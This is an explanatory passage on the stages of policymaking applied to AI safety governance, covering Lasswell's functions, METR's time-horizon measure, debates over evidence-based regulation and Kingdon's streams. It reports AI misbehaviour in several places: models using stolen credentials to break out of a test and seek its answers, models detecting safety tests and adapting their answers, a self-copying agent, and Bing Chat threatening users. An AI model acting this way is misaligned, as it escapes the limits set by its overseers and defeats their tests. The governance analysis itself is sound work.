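# The stages of policy change and where AI safety work fits

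## The seven stages and where the model came from

The stage model, or policy cycle, divides public policymaking into steps that run from noticing a problem to ending or renewing the policy meant to deal with it. Political scientists have drawn up many versions, including one with seven stages: research, agenda-setting, formulation, legitimation, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance or termination. People who work on the governance of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors) use such models mostly to sort out who studies the danger, who drafts the law, who lobbies for it, and who enforces it. Whether real policies pass through the stages in order is disputed. Wyatt's *Policy cycle models* dates the growing rejection of the cycle to the mid-1980s but still recommends it as a rough guide for policy managers.

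### One policy, seven stages

An invented example makes the stages easier to tell apart. Suppose a country is considering whether to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report serious incidents to the government.

In the research stage, people work out what the problem is, how bad it could get and what causes it. For example, a university group collects forty cases in which an AI system did something dangerous during testing or use, such as copying files to a server it was not permitted to use. The public has heard of only nine. Two companies ran into the same fault a year apart, and the second had no warning because the first had not disclosed it.

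Agenda-setting is the contest over which problems get officials' attention, and plenty of well-documented ones never get it. A problem is on the agenda once people with authority start treating it as something the government should deal with. The university's findings attract no interest for a year. Then an AI agent disables a hospital's booking system, a newspaper discovers that the developer had seen the same failure in testing, and a parliamentary committee calls hearings.

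Formulation turns a concern into a proposal with a goal and a policy instrument for reaching it, such as a licence, a reporting duty, a subsidy or liability for damage. Officials in the example prefer a reporting duty to a licence because they don't yet know enough to say which models should need one. They then have to decide what "serious" means, who receives the reports and how fast companies must file. The first draft gives companies 72 hours. Developers object that nobody understands a failure that quickly, so the drafters settle on a short notice within 72 hours and a full report after thirty days.

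Legitimation involves building enough support for a policy and having a body with authority formally adopt it. Milan's *The six supposed stages of 'the policy cycle'* quotes a 1984 definition by the political scientists Norman Vig and Michael Kraft that covers both: "mobilization of support and enactment". In the example, the government has no majority. A small party gets the exemption it wants for start-ups, the industry association drops its opposition in return for a promise that the reports will stay confidential, and the bill passes by six votes.

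In the next stage, implementation, agencies and companies carry out the law. The country's cybersecurity agency builds a reporting form and publishes guidance. It wants twelve engineers but hires only five, because the companies it oversees pay three times as much. The developers also have to make sure that an employee who sees a model misbehave at two in the morning knows whom to call. In the first year, the agency receives 31 reports.

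Those 31 reports are an output, something the policy produces directly, while an outcome is a change in the world, such as fewer accidents. In the evaluation stage, auditors, academics or the agency itself try to find out whether the policy has produced the outcomes people wanted, which outputs alone can't show. The national audit office finds that the reports arrive on time but that the agency has never passed a warning from one developer to another, so a second company could still run into a fault that the first has already reported.

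Eventually the government has to decide what happens to the policy, even if it decides by doing nothing. It can keep the policy, with or without changes (maintenance), replace it with another that has a related purpose (succession), or end it deliberately (termination). The law in the example expires after five years unless parliament renews it. Developers say that the reports cost them money and have led to nothing, and the audit partly supports them. Parliament renews the law anyway, adds a duty to circulate warnings, and pays researchers to study the reports on file. The model is a cycle because the end of one round supplies the research for the next.

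### From Lasswell's functions to a cycle

Most students learn about the policy cycle in connection with Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist who tried to found a new applied discipline called the policy sciences. The University of Auckland's introductory page *What is Public Policy?* gives the usual attribution, that Lasswell outlined the cycle in seven stages in 1956.

Lasswell's 1956 book, subtitled *Seven Categories of Functional Analysis*, describes seven jobs that every government performs in some fashion. Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022), in *A Diamond in the Rough*, set them out in modern terms. Intelligence is gathering information and planning. Recommending, which Lasswell also called promotion, is pressing the government to decide one way or another. Prescribing is formally enacting a policy. Invoking is setting up the legal and administrative machinery, including choosing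 who will enforce the rules. Applying is implementing the policy, appraisal is evaluating policies and their results, and termination is ending a policy.

Lasswell wanted to compare governments, and the textbook division into legislature, executive and judiciary was too narrow for that because courts and agencies also make binding policy and private bodies share in the work. Weible and colleagues read him as saying that several organisations can perform the same function at once, that a government can perform one function well and another hardly at all, and that the functions need not happen in order. For example, while parliament is still debating the reporting law (prescribing), the cybersecurity agency may already be collecting incident data under older powers (intelligence), and a court may be hearing a negligence claim about the hospital under existing law (applying).

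The sources give mixed evidence on how firmly Lasswell himself held that the functions have no fixed order. *Harold D. Lasswell*, a later chapter on the 1956 book, lists termination sixth and appraisal last, while Lasswell's own encyclopedia entry, *Policy Sciences*, reverses them. The difference hardly matters if the functions are a list of jobs, though it would if they were a timetable. But the chapter also calls the functions "stages", and Weible and colleagues concede that by 1971 Lasswell himself had begun to describe them as something like a sequence. The safest reading is that the 1956 scheme had no fixed order and that Lasswell later helped to make this less clear.

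Sources differ even on what the functions mean. In the encyclopedia entry, an official invokes a rule by provisionally classifying a concrete case under it, and applying the rule means making the final decision on that case. Under the reporting law, an agency official who tells a developer that last week's failure looks like a reportable incident would be invoking the law, and the agency would be applying it when it eventually issued a fine. Weible and colleagues place invoking much earlier, when the government builds the agency and gives it its powers.

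In 1970, Charles Jones adapted Lasswell's work and coined the term "policy cycle" in *Introduction to the Study of Public Policy*. *Assessing the Stages Model*, an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that Jones, like Lasswell, meant to describe the processes of policymaking and was not offering a full theory of them. Another source was David Easton's systems theory of the 1950s, which treated politics as a sealed box out of which policy emerges. *The Public Policy Cycle*, a teaching page from ProfWork, explains the stages as a way of breaking the contents of that box into separate pieces. Weible and colleagues also count the economist Herbert Simon's model of decision-making as a source.

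In *The Policy Sciences Emerge* (1974), Lasswell's student Garry Brewer then relabelled the functions as "six basic phases through which a policy or program passes over time". This changed the list from a description of what a whole government does all the time, across all its policies, to a description of a single policy from beginning to end. Brewer was writing for people who had begun to call themselves policy scientists and who needed a shared structure for their work. The article's abstract offers a "decision sequence" as a way to organise research on problems such as energy, communications and health.

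Textbooks then spread the model further. James Anderson's *Public Policy-Making* (1975) followed the cycle, as did a 1978 collection edited by Judith May and Aaron Wildavsky and a 1983 textbook by Brewer and Peter deLeon. Weible and colleagues point out that the cycle closely resembles the steps analysts learn for advising on a policy (define the problem, generate solutions, compare them, predict their effects, recommend one). This makes it appealing because it gives students a single sequence to remember, although the real process can unfold in dozens of ways.

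Authors have never agreed on the number of stages. The Auckland page gives five, following a 2006 chapter by Werner Jann and Kai Wegrich. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Public Policy Process* gives six and warns that they overlap. ROAMEF, a version for practitioners, stands for rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. The number depends on where an author chooses to divide a continuous process, and no finding shows that one number is correct.

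The political scientist Paul Cairney draws a six-stage cycle in *What does policymaking look like?* (2023), a post on the British government blog Public Policy Design. In the table, his cycle is between the example's seven stages and Lasswell's functions.

| Seven stages | Cairney's six stages | Nearest of Lasswell's functions (1956) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | (no separate stage) | Intelligence |
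| Agenda-setting | Agenda-setting | Recommending |
| Formulation | Policy formulation | Partly intelligence (planning), partly recommending |
| Legitimation | Legitimation | Prescribing |
| Implementation | Implementation | Invoking and applying |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | Appraisal |
| Maintenance or termination | Policy maintenance, succession or termination | Termination |

The seven-stage list differs from Cairney's only in its first stage, "research", which restores Lasswell's "intelligence". The Texas page also puts a step before agenda-setting, called problem identification, in which the public or an elite voices dissatisfaction with current policy. A research stage, by contrast, allows for a problem that hardly anyone is dissatisfied with yet. That suits advanced AI, because much of the worry is about systems that developers have not yet built.

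Putting research first obscures the fact that Lasswell saw intelligence as a permanent service, a network that keeps the government's picture of the world current. The agency that receives the 31 incident reports is gathering intelligence in his sense during what the seven-stage list counts as implementation. The formulation row is the loosest match in the table because Lasswell had no separate function for designing a policy, which the modern lists almost take for granted.

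### How AI governance writers took up the model

By 2019, people worried about AI had produced many policy proposals. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) list several, including a moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence, an international treaty, and a worldwide surveillance regime to catch rogue projects. They also cite sceptics of new regulation, such as Matthew Scherer and Michael Guihot and colleagues. Scherer argued that liability law and the concentration of AI research in large, visible companies already provide some incentive for care, while Guihot and colleagues warned that bans and rules imposed too early tend to harm a field. Perry and Uuk found very little work on how any such proposal becomes law.

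Perry and Uuk's central claim is that the process of making a policy also changes it. A proposal can leave the legislature distorted, too weak to matter, or counterproductive, and some proposals can't get through at all. Researchers therefore need to consider how the process will affect a policy as well as which policy would be best. Perry and Uuk wanted a new research field for this, which they named "AI policymaking strategy" and defined as the study of the policymaking process and its lessons for policy design, advocacy and AI governance as a whole.

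Perry and Uuk illustrate the point with Policy X, a law that would set up a narrow AI system to watch the world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The idea comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They ask whether a government could realistically pass the law, whether it would still do the same thing after legislators and officials had worked on it, and whether the surveillance would spread to other purposes over time. They leave aside whether the law would be wise. They also ask how fast governments can act at all, which affects what policy researchers should work on. If a law takes five years and dangerous systems are three years away, researchers should work on something else, even if that law is the best one on paper.

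Perry and Uuk also argue that the type of policy shapes the fight over it, an idea they take from the political scientist Theodore Lowi. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would move large sums between classes, so they expect a loud national dispute between two camps. For AI safety standards, which restrict the behaviour of companies, they expect a quieter struggle among regulators, experts and business. The order in which advocates attempt policies matters too, because some use less political capital than others or make later ones easier to pass. An advisory body might therefore come first.

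Perry and Uuk base all of this on general theories of policymaking. They wrote before the European Commission had drafted its AI regulation, and they had little AI legislation to test their expectations on. Their cycle has five steps: problem identification and agenda-setting (which they count as one), formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. It has no step for ending a policy, perhaps because there were so few AI policies to end.

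Other writers built their own versions around the people doing the work. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) describes a spectrum from foundational to applied work, in which each kind of work builds on the one before. Strategy research produces high-level goals, for example by estimating when transformative AI might arrive. Tactics research turns those goals into plans, and policy development turns the plans into precise requests that an official could act on. Advocates then work out who should make each request, to whom and when, and civil servants or companies implement the policy. Clarke adds that insight also flows backwards, since advocates learn what is politically possible and researchers should listen to them.

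The spectrum ends at implementation, so it leaves out checking whether a policy worked and deciding whether to keep it. Clarke guessed that about 60 people were then working on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects, and one reader commented that probably no idea in the field had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation. With so few policies in force, evaluation was not yet urgent. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, also focuses on the earlier stages. It sorts the work into problems, options and proposals, all of which come before a government adopts a policy.

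A more detailed map from 2022 does go further. It breaks AI governance into 17 activities connected along three routes: government lawmaking, norms and standards that an industry agrees on for itself, and campaigns inside a single company. The lawmaking route includes enforcement and policy evaluation, which sometimes feeds new recommendations. The map is most useful for the steps that the stage model groups under "implementation". After a law passes, regulators write guidance, standards bodies may turn it into technical requirements, compliance staff interpret the requirements, executives adjust the company's plans, and quality teams change their tests, all before an engineer does anything differently. The reporting duty could fail at any of these steps even if the statute remains intact.

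By 2025 the idea had become ordinary career advice. In *Don’t Say “I Want to Work In AI Policy”* (henryj, 2025), Henry Josephson, tired of hearing students say this, describes policy as a pipeline: people have ideas, others put the ideas into policy language, others try to persuade policymakers, and someone enforces the result. He advises students to pick a part of the pipeline and test whether the work suits them, because research requires deep knowledge of a subject, advocacy requires political skill, and implementation requires an understanding of bureaucracies. He doesn't claim the picture is original, and he admits that the real process is much less linear.

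No AI safety text appears to use exactly the seven stages of the table. The versions above begin and end at different points, but they share a practical interest in dividing policy into stages, so that people and money can go to the stage that needs them most. Discussions of AI safety usually call that stage the bottleneck. Here, the word means the stage at which an extra unit of effort would most raise the chance of a good policy taking lasting effect, though people also use it for whatever stage is slowest or most annoying. People disagree about where the bottleneck lies for AI safety, and the post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives one answer in its title. The bottleneck can also move. In the invented country, a better study of AI incidents might have made a great difference before the hearings. Two years later, when seven of the agency's twelve engineering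 posts were empty, permission to pay higher salaries would probably have done more.

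## Researching the problem

Officials who ask researchers about advanced AI may want to know whether a danger is real, when it will start to matter, or what a government could do about it. Each question needs a different kind of research. If an AI agent in a laboratory test copies itself to a server it has no permission to use, that is evidence of a risk. Estimating whether the problem will be urgent next year or in ten years takes a forecast, and judging whether a licence would work better than a reporting duty takes an analysis of the options. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. A minister can accept that a model deceived its testers and still reasonably doubt that any of the bills on her desk would help.

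### Who does the research and how it reaches officials

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, contains some of each. World leaders asked for a shared evidence base at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the second edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. The writers collect evidence on whether the risks are real, such as findings that models now notice more often when they are being tested. They address timing with four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration. They also describe policy options, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, but deliberately don't tell governments which to adopt.

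Almost every kind of research organisation contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Academics and researchers at non-profit institutes did most of the writing, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed it. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the UK government commissioned the work. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts. This helps the findings reach officials, because a ministry whose nominee commented on the chapter on cyberattacks, for example, already knows someone who can explain it. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

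In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that the evidence "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He hoped for serious conversations at the India AI Impact Summit that month but didn't expect treaties. Recommending nothing presumably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same document. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' own scientific panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, days before a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

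Some researchers work directly with the people who will use their findings. For *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues worked with Governor Gavin Newsom and his colleagues. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, works with AI companies. In a progress report, METR (2025) listed a review of Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risk and a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's work reaches governments mostly when a company publishes it or a body like Bengio's cites it.

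A state body can skip these steps. In 2023, the AI Security Institute began arranging tests of models before their release, and several other countries have since set up similar bodies. The institute's staff can brief ministers on results that a company would not want made public. They can also tell the government where it is unprepared. In early December 2026, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, the institute warned UK policymakers that the monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an even more direct link between testing and a decision in the United States, where the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that it could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

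### What technical research gives policymakers

Most of this evidence comes from technical safety research, much of which involves measuring what models can do. Even an inconclusive measurement can change a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before a model's release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in real use.

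Researchers also run controlled tests in which they give a model a goal and an opportunity to cheat, then read the logs to see whether it misbehaves. Sceptics can object that these situations are contrived, but that objection weakened somewhat in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the models used stolen or compromised credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers.

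The UN panel treated this as evidence about loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In February, five months before the breach, Bengio's other group had concluded that current systems weren't capable enough to pose this risk. The two judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier definition also required that there be no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the Hugging Face attack. But an official who had read only the February conclusion would have been poorly prepared for what happened that summer.

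Good behaviour in a test is now harder to interpret than bad behaviour. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the same December item from AIAIAI.FYI. Breaking a rule in a test still shows that a model can break it, but a model may follow the rule only because it has detected the test.

Researchers can also supply the tools for checking compliance with a rule. A law against releasing "dangerous" models is hard to enforce if nobody can measure danger. A law that applies above a certain amount of computing power is much easier to enforce, because the developer can count the calculations used in training and an inspector can check the count against the hardware. However, a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that computing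 power is a poor proxy for risk but argue that it may be the only workable one until agencies can run good evaluations themselves. They find it more acceptable for a registration requirement, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, than for a ban.

### A worked example: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known capability measurement in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for five hours, and models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

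METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow people). It then runs the AI model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve amounts to this:

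odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^b

The exponent *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are one to one, a 50% chance. METR also uses the curve to find the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
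|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.6, so the curve predicts that the model will succeed at roughly 70% of three-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is about two and a half times that of Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, but its 80% horizon is only 1.4 times as long. The increase in the 80% horizon matters more for judging how much work a company could give a model without checking the results.

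The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have accelerated since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The old collection gave 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about a month. Most people now quote a doubling time of four months.

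METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection of tasks. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, in the same update that added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The human times are uncertain too. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

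Even below 16 hours, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that for AI models, difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, the chart overstates the progress of models that improved within that easy range, and later gains were harder to achieve than they look.

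The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a score a computer can calculate, and the people METR times are new to the project. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show much shorter horizons in real work, and that OpenAI's internal figure for 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

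METR has tried to address part of this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

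An official can safely conclude from this that AI models are getting better at well-specified software tasks very quickly. But the horizon estimate is too uncertain to put in a statute. If a law had imposed new duties once a model reached a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could have shown in the summer of 2026 whether a model had reached it.

### How much evidence should come before regulation

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, saying that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued much the same that year. They wanted the risks behind any "highly committal policy", as Casper and colleagues quote them, to meet a high evidentiary standard. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Other sceptics doubt that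 the most extreme risks can meet any such standard. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a record without accidents proves little about a failure that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. The authors also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation, and they criticise five of the seventeen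 for not disclosing ties to AI companies. (When the group returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025, the article listed such ties.)

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 the UK had only one of the fifteen, its AI institute.

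The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In an interview about the *Science* article, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the article's key idea as getting policymakers to bring about credible evidence. The article also recommends testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers, and it acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. The remaining dispute is mainly over how much process rules cost. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering the wrong company "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration but less obvious for a full outside assessment.

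A good test of both arguments is a risk that hasn't yet caused harm, such as the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that dangerous capabilities appear before anyone is ready for them. METR staff studied this from inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

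That study wouldn't meet a high standard of evidence for a committal rule, such as a cap on the use of AI in AI research. It covers one company, its results have wide uncertainty, and nobody can point to a person who has been harmed. But it is hard to say what evidence would meet the standard in time. The UN panel warned in July that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That risk is clearest when a process feeds on itself, as when AI speeds up AI research. Casper and colleagues offer a better first step here. A law could require every frontier developer to measure how much AI is speeding up its research and let an outside body check the result.

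Their approach is weaker on how to respond to the reports, because a government that only collects them could watch the speed-up go from two to ten without acting. The *Science* paper offers an if-then rule that settles in advance what the government will do if a measurement reaches a given level. People who disagree about whether that will ever happen can still agree on the response. They would first have to agree on a measure, though, and the arguments over METR's chart suggest that this would be harder than agreeing on the response.

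### Where research gets stuck

Research on AI can go out of date before an official reads it. Bengio and his co-writers considered evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their report, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 70 minutes. METR, which measures this, needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, and in September its chart still had no values for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Longer test tasks would help, but a skilled person has to spend 100 hours on a 100-hour task to establish its length.

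The companies also hold much of the most useful evidence. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only when one counts unreleased models. METR saw such models at Anthropic, but its agreement allowed the company to redact anything that wasn't public. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Concern about rivals may be a sound reason to keep the evidence from the public, but it would be a much weaker reason to refuse a government agency a confidential copy. A legal duty could add that requirement to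 a voluntary arrangement.

Many papers don't address any decision that an official can take. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 call for evidence-based policy set milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, without making clear when anyone would have reached them. Even a sound finding that time horizons double every four months has a similar problem, because no official makes decisions about time horizons. The assessment of GPT-5.6 was different because it concerned one model, whose release was on hold until the result came in. To make the trend as useful, a researcher would have to propose which duty should begin at which time horizon, name the agency that would take the measurement, and say what should happen when the measurement fails.

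## Getting the problem onto the government's agenda

Even a finding that comes with a proposed duty and a named agency needs an official who has time for it. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives held a roundtable on AI, which an article on Rep. Min's official website describes. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. Others asked about pornographic images of real people, models that might, on moral grounds, block the military from using lethal force, and AI's energy use. Congress was also debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. Anyone who wanted to talk about losing control of advanced AI had to compete for attention with these debates and with other worries about AI.

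### How a condition becomes a problem

Decision-makers must ignore 99 issues for every one they focus on, according to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011). Governments cope by leaving most issues to small groups of officials and specialist organisations, which work simultaneously and mostly out of public view (parallel processing). Only a few issues reach senior politicians, who deal with them one at a time (serial processing).

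A specialist group often has reasons to keep its subject away from the top of government. It can present the problem as largely solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else, to protect its control over the issue, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a "policy monopoly". Outsiders can respond by "venue shopping", or taking the issue to another committee, court or level of government where people may be more receptive. In June 2025, well before the incidents that made the subject famous, loss of control over AI got one of its early hearings in Congress through a committee that deals with competition from China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its own systems. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had frightened many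 members.

Most bad conditions never become political problems. Perry and Uuk list three requirements: the public or some group has to find the condition intolerable, government has to be able to do something about it, and people generally have to see it as government's business. Opponents of AI regulation dispute the first two. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", which amounts to denying that an intolerable condition exists. House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that rushed regulation would lose the race with China and so threaten every American. If he is right about the race, a rule that slowed American companies could make people less safe.

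How people frame a condition also affects which solutions they will accept. Perry and Uuk give the example of public transport for disabled people. If officials see it as a transport problem, they can buy special vans, but if they see it as a civil rights issue, they have to rebuild buses and subways. Similarly, a lawmaker who thinks of advanced AI as a tool for hackers will want to restrict who can use it, while one who thinks developers may lose control of it will want a way to shut it down. The two could agree on how dangerous AI is and still vote for different bills.

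### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to explain why the US government suddenly takes up an issue it has ignored for years. His multiple streams framework adapts an older theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice arise more or less independently. People can therefore have a solution long before they find a problem to attach it to. Kingdon's version has three streams.

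The **problem stream** contains the conditions that people are trying to get officials to treat as problems. It also includes indicators, such as METR's time horizon, and focusing events, which are sudden events that draw public and official attention to a problem. People argue about what these indicators and events mean.

In the **policy stream**, specialists work on proposals whether or not anyone in power is interested. They check whether an idea would work and what it would cost, then revise it or drop it. For example, well before the summer of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would make developers test frontier models for loss of control.

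The **politics stream** covers elections, the public mood and the balance of power between parties and interest groups. It can change without any news about AI, for example when a new majority takes over the committees.

A policy window opens when officials accept the problem, a proposal is ready and the politics favours action, at the same time. Windows are short, and someone still has to use them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in connecting the proposal to the problem.

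Much of the job consists of being available. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who says congressional staff keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI". They have no further instructions. Such staff already accept there is a problem and will probably listen to the first credible person with a solution. Hammond's think tank trains mid-career staff in AI policy and helps run dinners and trips to San Francisco for more senior people, so they know whom to call.

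By mid-September 2026, Congress had ample evidence of a problem and several proposals, but political conditions were unfavorable. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the midterm elections, and both parties were divided internally. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

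Kingdon's framework explains this failure, but perhaps too easily, because an analyst can look back at any failed bill and find a stream that was missing. Predicting the failure would require knowing beforehand how much opposition is enough to close a policy window, and the framework has no measure for that.

### An experiment with 7,300 emails

Advocates who want a legislator's attention can lead with a story or with facts. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, compared the two approaches in a field experiment. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the United States. They registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering comparisons afterwards.

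The researchers sent each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email paired one kind of content (a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank) with one theme (technological competition or ethics). *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' later account, mentions a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Every email also included a webinar invitation. The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked through to the material or signed up for or attended the webinar.

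Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background-only email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well, so the gap is no reason to prefer stories. The ethical theme did as well as the competitive one with legislators of both parties. Legislators in states with no AI laws yet were more likely to respond, as were those in well-resourced legislatures. The latter finding is awkward for advocates, because part-time legislatures with hardly any staff probably need the help most.

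These are relative effects. If 50 out of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email (an invented figure), a 34% increase would mean 17 more offices. A click is also weak evidence that the legislator then wanted a law. The comparison email offered only a link to the think tank's website, so some of the increase may have come from giving people something specific to read about AI. The biggest limitation for AI safety work is that the study took place about a year before ChatGPT came out and focused on competition and ethics. A story about an AI agent that escapes from a test might do much better, or legislators might dismiss it as science fiction.

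### How much attention advanced AI gets

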